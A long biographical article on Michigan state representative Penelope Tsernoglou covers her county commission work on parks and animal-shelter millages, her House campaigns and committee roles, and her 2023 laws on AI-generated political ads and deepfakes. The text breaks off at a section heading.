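# Penelope Tsernoglou: from the Ingham County Board to AI legislation in the Michigan House

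## Victims' advocate, defense attorney and county commissioner, 2004–2016

Penelope Tsernoglou is a Democratic politician from East Lansing, Michigan, who has represented the 75th District in the Michigan House of Representatives since January 2023. The district covers parts of Clinton, Ingham and Shiawassee counties, near the state capital, Lansing. She previously worked as an advocate for victims of domestic violence and as a defense attorney, and served on the Ingham County Board of Commissioners from 2010 to 2016. She also owns a political consulting firm and ran unsuccessfully for the state House in 2018. Her legislative priorities include voting access, labor and criminal justice. She has addressed artificial intelligence through bills on deceptive political advertising, sexual deepfakes and employee monitoring.

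### Counties, millages, bills and deepfakes

In Michigan, an elected board of commissioners, each representing one district, sets the county's budget and policy. Ingham County includes Lansing, Michigan State University (MSU) and farming townships. Its board's responsibilities include the sheriff's budget, the health department, parks and animal control. Committees of commissioners usually vote on a resolution before the full board decides.

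A county that wants more money for a particular service often asks voters for a millage, a local property tax measured in mills. One mill is one dollar per thousand dollars of taxable value. Taxable value in Michigan is at most about half of a property's market value, so the owner of a $150,000 house with a taxable value of $75,000 pays $75 a year for each mill. Kara Hope, who chaired the Ingham board in 2016, told The State News (2016), MSU's student newspaper, that the advantage of a dedicated millage is that it "guarantees a revenue source for a particular service". The usual complaint is that each levy looks small by itself while the total keeps growing.

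Passing a state law takes more steps. A member of the 110-seat House introduces a bill, which receives a number, such as House Bill (HB) 5579, and goes to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill, send it on or take no action. If the full House passes it, the Senate goes through much the same steps, and both chambers have to agree on one text. The bill becomes a public act when the governor signs it or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Bills carry over from the first year of a two-year legislative session to the second, but unfinished bills lapse when the session ends. To revive one, a sponsor has to reintroduce it under a new number.

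A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The word came into use in late 2017, after Tsernoglou had left the county board, where she dealt with courts, parks and stray dogs.

### Legal work and Practical Political Consulting

Tsernoglou grew up in Southfield, a suburb of Detroit. She earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and sociology from the University of Michigan in 2001 and a law degree from the Detroit College of Law, now Michigan State University's law school, in 2004, according to the Michigan Department of Education's *Legislator Details*.

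After law school she became a victims' advocate for End Violent Encounters (EVE), which her official Michigan House Democrats biography describes as Lansing's first shelter for survivors of domestic violence, stalking and sexual assault. Through EVE she worked in the county sheriff's Domestic Violence Support Unit and in the Personal Protection Order office. A personal protection order is a civil court order that forbids a named person to threaten, follow or contact the petitioner. Petitioners can apply without a lawyer or a criminal charge, so many rely on an advocate for help.

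She later practiced criminal defense in Ingham and Eaton counties, representing juveniles and people who could not afford a lawyer. The state's record of her career lists her as a court-appointed attorney.

By early 2010 she also worked in political consulting. Lansing City Pulse, a local weekly, identified her boss at "Practical Political Consultants" as Mark Grebner, an Ingham County commissioner. Later accounts call the firm Practical Political Consulting, and the voter guide Branch (2026) describes it as nonpartisan. She had already managed the re-election campaign of Pat Lindemann, the county's elected drain commissioner, and she chaired the Ingham County Young Democrats.

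Tsernoglou later went from employee to owner of the firm. Grebner was still her boss in February 2010, but the public radio station WKAR introduced her as the firm's owner in its August 1, 2016 interview, *Ingham millage supporter cites "lots of problems" with existing animal shelter*.

### The 2010 special election

Marc Thomas, the commissioner for the 8th District in East Lansing, resigned in 2009. The county appointed Shelby Bupp to replace him, but Bupp withdrew from the race to keep the seat, as Pohl reported in *Penelope Tsernoglou wins Ingham Co. commission primary* (2010). That left four Democrats in a special primary on February 23, 2010, the only contest on the ballot. Robert Alexander, twice the party's nominee for Congress, was the favorite. Early internal polling showed Tsernoglou behind by three to one, and Grebner advised her to give up.

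Tsernoglou, then 30, looked for votes in the Brody complex, a group of MSU dormitories that made up most of the district's 1st precinct. Students there hardly ever voted in local primaries; seven people had done so in August 2008. She visited Brody daily and wrote dozens of Christmas cards to its residents. By noon on election day, only six people in the precinct had voted. Twenty volunteers then went through the dormitories and sent students to the polling place, and 87 people had voted by the time the polls closed.

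All 87 had voted for Tsernoglou. Across the district she received 492 votes to Alexander's 470, with 191 for Peter Dewan and 112 for Lee Reimann. She had trailed Alexander by 65 votes outside the 1st precinct, so the dormitories decided the result, although their turnout was the lowest of the district's precincts. "I actually thought my campaign volunteers had added the numbers wrong," she told City Pulse. No Republican or minor-party candidate had filed, so she won the May 4 general election unopposed.

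Tsernoglou now served on the board with her employer, Grebner. He asked the other commissioners to keep the two of them off the same committees, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The arrangement did not cover the full board, where both still voted, and by November Grebner was its incoming chair.

### Committees and boards

Tsernoglou first served on the Law Enforcement and Judiciary committees. In *Guest Blogger* (2010), a post for a fellow commissioner's blog, she called both "perfect for me", citing her defense work, her advocacy out of the sheriff's office and her long service as an animal control volunteer. She also joined the county Women's Commission and the Tri-County Aging Consortium, and expected to become vice-chair of the Finance Committee in 2011 and to start work with the parks board. Her later committees included County Services and Law & Courts. Outside the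 county board, she served on the Capital Area Michigan Works! Board, the Ingham Drain Board of Determination and a subcommittee of East Lansing's Human Relations Commission that dealt with federal community development grants.

The same post shows some of the daily work. The county health department was interested in a vacant insurance building in East Lansing for a health center focused on older patients, while a developer wanted to tear it down and build a pharmacy. The city would decide on the rezoning, but most of the constituents who had a view opposed the pharmacy, and Tsernoglou was "inclined to agree" with them.

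### The trails and parks millage

The Michigan House Democrats' biography says she "spearheaded the development and passage" of two millages, one for trails and one for an animal shelter. This claim is more plausible for the shelter than for the trails.

By August 2012 the board was considering a countywide parks tax at the request of Lansing's mayor, Virg Bernero, who wanted a half-mill levy on that November's ballot to support city parks that drew visitors from the whole region. Lansing City Pulse's *Countywide parks millage* reported Grebner's irritation that a multimillion-dollar proposal had arrived by telephone, eight days before the ballot deadline. Tsernoglou said in the board's debate that she supported a parks millage, according to Commissioner Andy Schor's Schorblog (2012). The board tabled the idea. Lansing city councilwoman Jody Washington welcomed the delay in WKAR's *Lansing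 Councilwoman* (2012), complaining that residents were being "millaged to death".

The county's Park Commission revived the idea by endorsing a half-mill levy for trails and parks ahead of the 2014 elections. In March 2014 the county commissioners set up a task force to assess the need, decide how to use the money and write the ballot language. Under the Ingham County Board of Commissioners' *Resolution Establishing a Trails and Parks Task Force* (2014), Carol Koenig chaired it and Tsernoglou was one of its twelve members. Tsernoglou had also voted in committee to create it. She may well have done more than the membership list shows, but Koenig formally led the task force, and Bernero had originally pushed for the idea.

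Voters approved the tax on November 4, 2014, with nearly 55% in favor. The rate was 0.5 mill for six years, or $25 a year on a house worth $100,000. The county expected it to raise about $3.5 million a year, or roughly $21 million over the first levy, which is consistent with the "over $20 million" in her biography.

Opposition was strongest in the rural townships. Randy Schafer, a Republican commissioner from Williamston, argued in Lansing City Pulse's *Parks and trails millage* that "the out-county heavily subsidizes Lansing". He noted that the county had recently handed two parks to local governments, which left 13 townships with no county-supported park. Brian Reed, the city manager of Leslie, in the south of the county, told Second Wave Media that people there expected to pay without seeing a local benefit. After the vote, a second task force, under Commissioner Teri Banas, worked out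 how to spend the money. Banas warned that new trail could cost $1 million a mile. Some cyclists complained instead that the county was diverting trail money to parks, according to East Lansing Info's *Trail Repairs Delayed, Bicyclists Question Proposed Use of Millage Funds*.

By 2026 the millage had paid for more than 100 projects, according to East Lansing Info's *Know the Ballot*. They include accessible kayak launches and fishing docks at Hawk Island park in Lansing, a disc golf course in Haslett, and many repairs to bridges, paths and restrooms. A continuous trail now runs from Delhi Township to Lansing's Old Town district. East Lansing has received more than $3.3 million, largely for its Northern Tier Trail. The tax has also grown more popular. Its renewal won 75% of the vote in 2020, and East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Election Results* reported at least 74% in favor when voters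 renewed it again in August 2026. Schafer's point about who pays and who benefits is harder to settle from countywide totals, because most voters live in and around Lansing.

### The animal shelter millage

Ingham County's animal shelter dated from 1971. All its rooms shared the same air, so infections spread easily, and the staff had turned a janitor's closet into a cat room. In 2016 the commissioners proposed a six-year tax of 0.24 mill to replace the building and pay for more staff. The owner of a $150,000 house would pay $18 a year, and the tax would raise about $1.64 million in its first year.

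The proposal met opposition in the board's committees, and the county's *Resolution to Submit to the Electorate a Special Millage Question* (2016) records each vote. Law & Courts approved it on April 14, with Tsernoglou in favor and only Schafer against. On April 19 it failed in County Services on a 3–3 tie. Tsernoglou again voted yes, while Rebecca Bahar-Cook and Koenig, who had chaired the trails task force, voted no. Bahar-Cook voted yes the next day in the Finance Committee, which approved the measure 4–2. The full board adopted it on April 26.

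The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce wanted the county to rank its "needs" above its "wants" and look for partners before asking for a new tax. The obvious partner was the Capital Area Humane Society, a private charity that already sheltered animals for two neighboring counties. John Dinon, the county shelter's director, doubted that the society could or would take another 3,000 animals. Its president, Julia Willson, disagreed. In Lansing City Pulse's *Millage would raise $9.6M*, she wrote that the society "could easily play a much larger role" and that the county had shown very little interest in working with it. Commissioner Tsernoglou arranged to meet Willson about a partnership. Washington also opposed this millage, arguing that people in need and crumbling infrastructure should come first.

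Tsernoglou argued for the tax on WKAR the day before the vote, and voters approved it on August 2, 2016. In September the board capped the project's cost at $7,777,704. Lansing City Pulse's *Groundbreaking expected in May for Ingham Co.'s new animal shelter* gave a lower price of $7.1 million, of which the millage would supply $6.8 million and a nonprofit fund had pledged the rest. Her biography's figure of $7 million is therefore about right for the building. The whole levy was expected to raise close to $10 million over six years because it also covered operations.

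The new shelter in Mason is larger than the old one but smaller than Dinon described during the campaign. Dinon had spoken of 21,000 square feet, but Granger Construction's *Ingham County Animal Control Center* gives 17,000 for the building, which the contractor finished in 2019. The design included surgical bays, a separate air system for cats, and kennels that staff could clean without handling dangerous dogs.

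It is reasonable to say that Tsernoglou "spearheaded" the shelter effort, although county resolutions name committees as sponsors and so cannot prove that any one commissioner led it. She voted for the shelter question in both of her committees, took on the talks with the Humane Society and argued on the radio for the tax. She had also volunteered with animal control for years before she held office.

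WKAR understated her tenure when it introduced her in that August 2016 interview as about to finish four years on the board. The Ingham County Board of Commissioners' *District 8-Commissioner Penelope Tsernoglou* dates her election to May 4, 2010, and she was writing about board business that November and debating the parks tax in August 2012. She was still voting in committee on October 13, 2016, according to the Ingham County Board of Commissioners (2016). She therefore served for more than six years, from 2010 to 2016, first for the last months of Thomas's term and then for the three full two-year terms that her official biography counts.

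## Elections, committee posts and priorities in the Michigan House, 2017–2026

### House campaigns, 2018–2024

Tsernoglou did not seek another term on the county board in 2016. In May 2017 she entered the race for the state House in the 69th District, where term limits kept Sam Singh, a fellow Democrat, from running again. She called herself "a fighter for progressive values", according to WKAR's *Tsernoglou announces House bid in 69th* (2017).

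Tsernoglou lost the August 2018 Democratic primary to Julie Brixie, 36.6% to 47.5%. The primary effectively decided the seat, since Brixie won 71.6% in November. Teri Banas, who had led the county's second trails task force, came third with more votes than the 1,700 separating Tsernoglou from Brixie. Banas and Tsernoglou both came from the county board, but a split vote between them is an unlikely explanation for the loss, because Tsernoglou would have needed about 84% of Banas's voters to overtake Brixie.

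Michigan redrew its legislative districts before the 2022 election, and Tsernoglou ran in the new 75th District, which includes the part of East Lansing north of Grand River Avenue and had about 92,000 residents in 2024. She raised $125,627, more than twice the $53,788 she raised for her first campaign. This time she won a majority in a three-way primary, with 53.9%, and then beat the Republican Chris Stewart with 60.0%. The vote counts below come from Ballotpedia's *Penelope Tsernoglou*.

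| Election | Tsernoglou | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 Democratic primary, 69th District | 5,732 (36.6%) | Julie Brixie 7,432 (47.5%); Teri Banas 2,487 (15.9%) |
| August 2022 Democratic primary, 75th District | 6,965 (53.9%) | Emily Stivers 5,093 (39.4%); Don Keskey 870 (6.7%) |
| November 2022 general election, 75th District | 26,106 (60.0%) | Chris Stewart (R) 17,406 (40.0%) |
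| August 2024 Democratic primary, 75th District | 11,671 (100%) | None |
| November 2024 general election, 75th District | 31,024 (59.1%) | Frank Lambert (R) 21,457 (40.9%) |

Her 2024 opponent, Frank Lambert of Haslett, had worked for General Motors for 22 years. He accepted the label of moderate Republican and volunteered that he would vote against "right to work", the policy that lets employees in unionized workplaces decline to pay union fees. In East Lansing Info's *Know the Candidates*, he complained that the state overrode local governments on solar and wind farms and had given GM hundreds of millions of dollars just to keep existing jobs. About 9,000 more people voted in the district than in 2022, and Tsernoglou's share of the vote fell by less than a percentage point.

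### Chair of the Elections Committee, 2023–2024

Democrats won 56 of the 110 House seats in 2022, which gave them control of the committees. Tsernoglou became chair of the Elections Committee in January 2023, within days of taking her oath.

A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and when members vote on them, so a bill the chair never schedules usually goes no further. The chair still needs a majority of the committee to send a bill on, and House leaders decide whether the full chamber considers it.

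Much of the committee's agenda came from Proposal 2, a constitutional amendment that voters approved in November 2022. It provided for nine days of early in-person voting, ballot drop boxes and prepaid postage for absentee ballots, but the Legislature had to write the detailed rules. Tsernoglou made this one of her aims as chair, according to the Michigan House Democrats (2023). She also wanted to make voting easier for college students, older people and rural voters, and to get local clerks and election workers the resources they needed.

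Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed 23 election bills on November 30, 2023 (Michigan House Democrats, 2023). They included a four-bill package on AI in political advertising, with Tsernoglou as lead sponsor. Michigan also made it a crime that year to intimidate election officials in order to interfere with their work. In November 2024, the House voted to prohibit guns at polling places, which would protect poll workers and voters.

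Tsernoglou told East Lansing Info that several dozen laws had come through her committee, making Michigan "one of the top states in voter access and democracy". As chair, she can fairly claim some credit for those laws, but not all of them began as her bills. She introduced nearly three dozen bills across all subjects in her first term, and only some became law.

Her other assignments in January 2023 were the Criminal Justice and Judiciary committees and the Housing Subcommittee of the Economic Development and Small Business Committee. By the 2024 campaign she was also serving on Insurance and Financial Services. She connected the criminal justice work with her years as an attorney and victims' advocate, and cited bills on taking firearms from people who commit domestic violence.

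### In the minority, 2025–2026

Republicans won the House in November 2024 by 58 seats to 52, Matt Hall became speaker, and Tsernoglou lost her committee chair. The Michigan House Democrats list her assignments for 2025–2026 as the Oversight Committee and two of its subcommittees, one on public health and food security and the other on state and local assistance programs. She is minority vice chair of the state and local assistance subcommittee. A minority vice chair is the panel's senior member from the smaller party and can question witnesses and organize colleagues, but the majority's chair sets the schedule.

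The oversight post let Tsernoglou take part in inquiries into how agencies and programs work, but election bills now went to a new Election Integrity Committee under Republican control.

In April 2026, the *Penelope Tsernoglou* page on LegiList, a bill tracker run by one developer, listed twelve of her bills from the session. Eleven were still in committee, and one, HB 4048, which deals with sentencing for sexual deepfakes, had become law. The list leaves out the animal shelter and PFAS bills described below, but it gives a fair idea of how rarely a minority member's bills advance. Minority status cannot be the whole explanation, because several of these ideas had also failed to become law while Democrats held the House.

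In October 2025, Tsernoglou voted for the bipartisan state budget, which included $750,000 to repair the Lake Lansing Dam in Haslett.

### Disputes over voting rules

With Republicans setting the agenda, much of Tsernoglou's work on elections shifted to opposing their proposals. The first was House Joint Resolution B, introduced in January 2025, which would require people to prove their citizenship before registering to vote. A birth certificate, passport or naturalization certificate would count as proof. Tsernoglou condemned the resolution as unnecessary because the law already allows only citizens to vote.

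Republicans answer that current law relies largely on an applicant's sworn statement, which can be false or mistaken. They could also cite a Michigan case from October 2024, when a University of Michigan student who was a Chinese citizen registered and voted in Ann Arbor, and officials could not retrieve the ballot before it was counted. Supporters argue that an unlawful vote cancels a lawful one, and that checking papers at registration would prevent unlawful votes instead of leaving prosecutors to deal with them afterwards.

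The main objection is that some citizens do not have the papers. A passport costs money, and a birth certificate may not match a married name. Known cases of noncitizen voting are rare, so even if the paperwork deterred only a small share of eligible voters, the lawful votes lost could easily outnumber the unlawful votes prevented. That seems the stronger argument on the numbers, although it does not answer the complaint that the present system depends on trust.

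The Election Integrity Committee approved the resolution on March 11, 2025. The Legislature needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to put a constitutional amendment before voters. That is 74 votes in the House, so the resolution would need at least 16 Democrats even if every Republican voted for it.

HB 4707, which would ban ranked choice voting, including in local elections, got further. The House passed it on August 20, 2025, after the state Board of Canvassers had approved a proposed petition to bring the system to Michigan. In a ranked choice election, voters list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots. Tsernoglou spoke against the ban on the House floor.

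Opponents of ranked choice voting say that it makes ballots harder to understand and delays results. They also point out that some ballots drop out of the count when voters have ranked only candidates who have lost, so the winner may lack a majority of everyone who voted. Supporters reply that people can back their favorite without helping to elect the candidate they like least. A statewide ban also raises the question of local control, since East Lansing voters had approved ranked choice voting for city elections in 2023, subject to state law allowing it. The bill still had to pass the Senate, where Democrats held 20 of the 38 seats.

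Tsernoglou announced her own program, the Security, Accountability, and Noninterference in our Elections (SANE) Plan, in May 2025 with Representatives Stephen Wooden and Matt Koleszar. The three planned to introduce bills to carry it out. According to Michigan House Democrats' *Rep. Tsernoglou's News*, the plan was meant to make cheating harder for politicians as well as voters, and one of its bills would ensure that legislators live in the districts they represent. Another election bill, HB 4357, would change the date on which township officers take office. It was in committee in April 2026.

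She has also taken positions on federal disputes over voting. In July 2024 the Trump campaign and the Republican National Committee sued Whitmer and Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson for designating veterans' and small-business offices as voter registration sites, arguing that the Legislature had not authorized this. Tsernoglou called the suit "a blatant attempt to disenfranchise Michigan voters". That October she led House Democrats in a statement supporting two federal voting rights bills, and in April 2026 she and Wooden denounced an executive order by President Trump on mail ballots as an intrusion on the states' authority. These positions are compatible because the US Constitution lets states run congressional elections subject to rules made by Congress, but gives the president no similar power to override them.

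### PFAS chemicals

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers use to make products resist water and oil. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". They can contaminate drinking water and pose a range of health risks. Michigan first discovered PFAS contamination in 2010.

In April 2024 Tsernoglou and the House majority floor leader, Abraham Aiyash, announced two bills to phase out PFAS in a wide range of products. She wanted manufacturers to disclose PFAS and to stop adding them where they were not essential. She told East Lansing Info that some products would not work without the chemicals, but that in many others "they're just put in there for convenience sake". Deciding which uses are essential is difficult, since a manufacturer and a regulator may disagree about when a substitute is good enough.

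The 2024 bills did not become law. Tsernoglou returned to the subject in April 2026 with a larger package, HB 5890–5898, which would regulate PFAS and provide relief to people they affect. Representatives Jennifer Conlin and Phil Skaggs and the Great Lakes PFAS Action Network joined her at the announcement. The package came late in the session, when Republicans controlled the House. In August 2025, she and seven other Democrats had attacked a House Republican budget for cutting $200 million from the state's environment department and more than $20 million for safe drinking water.

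### Animals and crime victims

Tsernoglou was interested in animal welfare long before she joined the House, and had worked for the county shelter millage. In October 2024 she and two other Democrats introduced HB 6015–6017 to deal with animals left outside in dangerous weather. Local agencies said they could not always rescue such animals, partly because the law's definition of adequate shelter did not account for a dog's breed or coat length, even though a shelter that is adequate for a husky may not protect a short-haired dog.

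The bills lapsed at the end of the year, and Tsernoglou brought the idea back in 2025 with two Republicans, Joseph Aragona and Brian BeGole. Their bills, HB 4030–4032, became known as "Buddy's Law", after a dog that froze to death in 2021 when his owner left him chained outside. Recruiting Republican sponsors was sensible because their party held the House majority, but the Michigan House Democrats report no further steps after the bills were introduced. Two related bills, HB 4130 on the state's animal welfare fund and HB 4649 on sentencing for crimes against animals, were in committee in April 2026.

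Tsernoglou's HB 6013 combined this interest with her earlier work for survivors of domestic violence. Michigan's Crime Victims Services Commission can reimburse certain moving costs for victims whose safety is at risk. The bill would have added short-term pet boarding and pet-related housing deposits, because some people stay with an abuser when they cannot take an animal with them. She introduced it in October 2024, with three months left in the session. She and Representative Kimberly Edwards revived the proposal in December 2025, and the new bill on pet expenses, HB 5409, was in committee in April 2026.

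In February 2026, she also reintroduced a bill, HB 5580, that would stop property insurers from asking what breed of dog lives in a home, or from denying coverage or raising premiums because of the breed. Insurers generally defend breed rules as a way to price the risk of costly bite claims. Tsernoglou regards these rules as discrimination based on pedigree or looks. The bill was in committee in April 2026.

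### Courts, housing and wages

Several less prominent bills follow from her legal work. HB 4094 would change which people with criminal records can serve on juries and limit peremptory challenges, which let lawyers remove potential jurors without giving a reason. She and four other Democrats had introduced a jury reform package in April 2024. HB 4633 would revise the duties of guardians and conservators, who manage the affairs of people who cannot manage their own.

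HB 4983 would change the redemption period in evictions, the time a tenant has to fix the problem before losing the home. HB 4317 would increase penalties for employers who violate wage and benefit law, and HB 4625 would make wording in the workers' compensation act gender neutral. All five bills were in committee in April 2026.

That month Tsernoglou and members of both parties also introduced House Resolution 284. It would create a special committee to examine allegations of abuse at the Interlochen Center for the Arts and the center's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

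### The 2026 election and the next House

Tsernoglou had no opponent in the August 2026 Democratic primary, according to Branch. Democrats regained the House in the general election on November 3. The next morning, Hermani (2026), in *Democrats take full control of Legislature, Michigan government. What to expect*, reported that they had won at least 60 seats. The final count was 63 Democrats and 47 Republicans. Democrats also kept the Senate and the governorship, which Benson won.

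No reliable source gives Tsernoglou's own result, but her earlier margins and the Democrats' statewide gains make a third term likely. *Michigan House of Representatives Announces 104th Legislative Leadership Team* (Chambers, 2026) names Ranjeev Puri as the next speaker and Conlin, Tsernoglou's partner on the PFAS bills, as majority whip. Tsernoglou is not among the five leaders named, and the announcement does not cover committee chairs.

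The change of control improves the prospects for Tsernoglou's kind of legislation. Benson promised in her victory speech that Democrats would pass a state voting rights act. But any of Tsernoglou's bills still unfinished at the end of December 2026 will have to start again in 2027.

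## The 2023 laws on AI in election advertising

Tsernoglou's first legislation on AI grew out of her work on elections. On October 12, 2023, nine months after she became chair of the Elections Committee, she and three colleagues introduced HB 5141–5145, a package on AI-made political ads and deepfakes. The others were Democrats Ranjeev Puri of Canton and Noah Arbit of West Bloomfield, and Republican Matthew Bierlein of Vassar.

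### Origins of the package

The sponsors wanted rules in place before the 2024 presidential election because national campaigns had already begun to experiment with AI. An Associated Press report in Newsday described an ad, released by the Republican National Committee in April 2023, that used fake but realistic photographs to show boarded-up shops and military patrols after a Biden re-election. The ad disclosed its use of AI in small print. In July, a group supporting Ron DeSantis cloned Donald Trump's voice to make him seem to read aloud something he had only posted online. Congress had not passed a law on the subject, and the Federal Election Commission had only invited public comment on a petition from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

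Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that Public Citizen helped write Michigan's law and those of several other states, so Tsernoglou was adapting a national model as well as pursuing her own interest. In her public explanations in 2023, she stressed the general danger more than any particular incident. In a radio interview for WDET's *Michigan bill aims to regulate artificial intelligence in political campaigns*, she described AI-generated images as "almost indistinguishable" from real ones.

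Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson supported the bills, and her department testified for them. In early November she went to Washington to urge senators to pass a similar federal bill. She also asked for federal money so that states could hire staff to deal with AI and teach voters to spot deepfakes.

### The October 2023 hearing

The Elections Committee took up the bills on October 17. Tsernoglou played a recording in which President Biden seemed to praise her legislation, then told her colleagues that it was fake. A friend had made it with an AI tool in about three minutes, according to Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site. The voting rights group Voters Not Politicians released a deepfake the same day showing three former Michigan governors cheering for Ohio State's football team.

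Erin Schor of the Department of State compared the proposed labels to the "paid for by" notices that political ads already carried. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, thought political deepfakes were almost certain to become common unless legislators acted.

Some Democrats on the committee worried about punishing ordinary people. At that point, the bills covered unpaid posts as well as ads, with a $250 fine for a first offense and possible jail time for later offenses. Jamie Churches, a former teacher, feared that teenagers trying to go viral would not understand the consequences. Dylan Wegela wanted a clear line between "uncle Bob" making a deepfake and political professionals misleading voters. Tsernoglou replied that the first fine would serve as a warning, and she invited amendments.

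Republican Rachelle Smit objected to how quickly the bills were moving, five days after their introduction, and wanted to hear more from experts. Tsernoglou answered that the Legislature had about two months left to pass them if the rules were to cover the 2024 campaign. The committee approved the package 6–0, with Smit and the other Republican, Jay DeBoyer, declining to vote. Sheri Ritchie registered the opposition of four activist groups but did not speak, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023).

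### Five bills, four laws

The House passed all five bills on November 1. The Senate amended and passed four of them on November 9, and the House accepted the changes the same day. Governor Whitmer signed the four on November 30, and they took effect on February 13, 2024, two weeks before Michigan's presidential primary. According to Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections*, only Texas, Minnesota, California and Washington had regulated AI in elections earlier.

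The votes below come from LegiScan's *MI HB5141* (2023) and from MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5143 / Public Act 264* (2023), *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023) and *2023 House Bill 5145 / Public Act 266* (2023).

| Bill and sponsor | Subject | House, Nov. 1 | Senate, Nov. 9 | House, Nov. 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 5141, Tsernoglou (D) | Disclaimers on AI-made ads | 59–51 | 20–16 | 60–46 | Public Act 263 |
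| HB 5142, Puri (D) | Sentencing for repeat ad violations | Passed | No vote | No vote | Not enacted |
| HB 5143, Bierlein (R) | Definition of AI | 63–47 | 20–16 | 61–45 | Public Act 264 |
| HB 5144, Tsernoglou (D) | Materially deceptive media | 60–50 | 20–16 | 61–45 | Public Act 265 |
| HB 5145, Arbit (D) | Sentencing for repeat deepfake offenses | 58–52 | 20–16 | 58–48 | Public Act 266 |

Tsernoglou welcomed the "bipartisan support" for the package, which did have Republican backers, but only a few. Democrats held 56 House seats, so Bierlein's definition bill must have won at least seven Republican votes on November 1 and Arbit's sentencing bill at least two. In the Senate, the 20 votes in favor equaled the number of Democrats. Two Republicans besides Bierlein, Bill Schuette and Joseph Aragona, co-sponsored some of the bills, but Aragona took his name off HB 5141 on the day the House voted.

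### Disclaimers on paid ads

HB 5141 applies to paid advertisements about a candidate, an election or a ballot question if they contain images, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" by AI. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263, Public Acts of 2023* (2023) requires these ads to disclose the use of AI clearly. On a graphic, the disclosure's letters must be at least as large as most of the other text. An audio ad needs a spoken notice of at least three seconds at the beginning or end. A video with sound needs the spoken notice and at least four seconds of readable text.

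A first violation carries a civil fine of up to $250, and each later one up to $1,000. These fines are small for a statewide campaign, but each offending ad counts as a separate violation.

The act punishes a missing AI disclaimer more severely in recorded phone calls than in television advertisements, where the fine is $250. A recorded call must include a disclaimer if it expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question and AI generated all or most of it. The Legislature put this rule in an older section of campaign finance law, under which a knowing violation is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 93 days in jail.

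The ad rule exempts satire and parody, stations that are paid to air political ads, and news broadcasts that make clear the material is not genuine. Websites and newspapers are exempt if they give advertisers a written policy requiring the disclaimer. The rule also exempts businesses regulated by the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission.

The House had passed a much harsher version. A first unlabeled ad would have been a misdemeanor, and a third a felony with up to two years in prison, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023). The Senate replaced these penalties with civil fines and dropped the separate rule for unpaid posts, which addressed much of what concerned Churches and Wegela. The removal of the felony probably also explains why HB 5142 failed, since Puri's bill would have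 added sentencing guidelines for it. The bill went to the Senate elections committee on November 2 and never advanced.

Bierlein's HB 5143 supplies the definition of AI that the other laws use. It describes AI as a machine-based system that works toward goals set by people, making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect the physical world or a virtual one. The Senate added a description of how these systems turn their inputs into models and use those models to produce options. The definition fits software that makes recommendations or decisions better than software that generates images, but the lawmakers clearly meant it to cover image and voice generators.

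### Materially deceptive media

HB 5144 is the package's deepfake law. It covers unpaid posts as well as ads, but only in narrow circumstances. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265, Public Acts of 2023* (2023) defines materially deceptive media as an image, audio or video that meets three conditions:

- It falsely depicts a person's speech or conduct.
- A reasonable viewer or listener would believe the depiction.
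- AI produced it.

Distributing such media is a crime only if the distributor knows that it is false, acts within 90 days before an election, and intends both to harm a candidate and to change votes by deceiving people. The harm and the change in votes must also be reasonably likely. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A new violation within five years of a conviction is a felony that carries up to five years in prison and a $1,000 fine. Arbit's HB 5145 places that felony in the state's sentencing guidelines, which judges may depart from.

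A disclaimer makes the same material legal. It must state that the media has been manipulated by technical means and that the speech or conduct did not occur. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout. If the creator edited an existing recording, the new version must also cite the original source.

The Legislature narrowed the bill in two ways. Tsernoglou's original version would also have covered people who recklessly disregarded whether something was fake, but the final law requires actual knowledge. The introduced text, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023), also applied to fakes made by other technical means, so it could have covered a skillful Photoshop edit. The Senate limited the law to AI. The earlier wording was better on this point. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Jackson that the method should not matter,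 because a Photoshop fake or an actor can deceive people just as well.

### The fake Biden recording as a test

As an example of how the rule works, suppose that on February 20, 2024, a week before a primary in which Biden was a candidate, someone had sent Michigan voters the recording that Tsernoglou played in committee.

A proper disclaimer would have protected the sender, whatever the motive. For audio, a speaker must read the disclaimer clearly at the beginning and end, in the language of the recording. Tsernoglou explained the clip only after it had finished, which would not have been enough. However, she did not need the exemption, because she was warning legislators about deepfakes and did not intend to deceive voters.

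Without a disclaimer, the result depends on what the fake Biden voice says. The table compares the original recording with a hypothetical one in which the same voice announces that Biden has quit the race.

| Legal element | Biden praises the bills | Biden announces that he has quit |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely depicts a person's speech | Yes | Yes |
| A reasonable listener would believe it | Probably, if the voice is convincing | Probably, if the voice is convincing |
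| Produced by AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sender knows it is false | Yes, if the sender knows its origin | Yes, if the sender knows its origin |
| Sent within 90 days before an election | Yes | Yes |
| Intended and likely to harm a candidate | Doubtful, since the praise does Biden little harm | Yes, if the sender wants to cost him votes |
| Intended and likely to change votes by deception | Doubtful | Yes, if the sender wants supporters to stay home or switch |
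| Outcome | Probably legal | Probably a crime |

Because HB 5144 requires harm to a candidate, it would not cover, for example, a deepfake about a ballot proposal unless it also targeted someone running for office. The ad rule in HB 5141 does cover ballot questions, but only for paid advertisements.

### Going to court before election day

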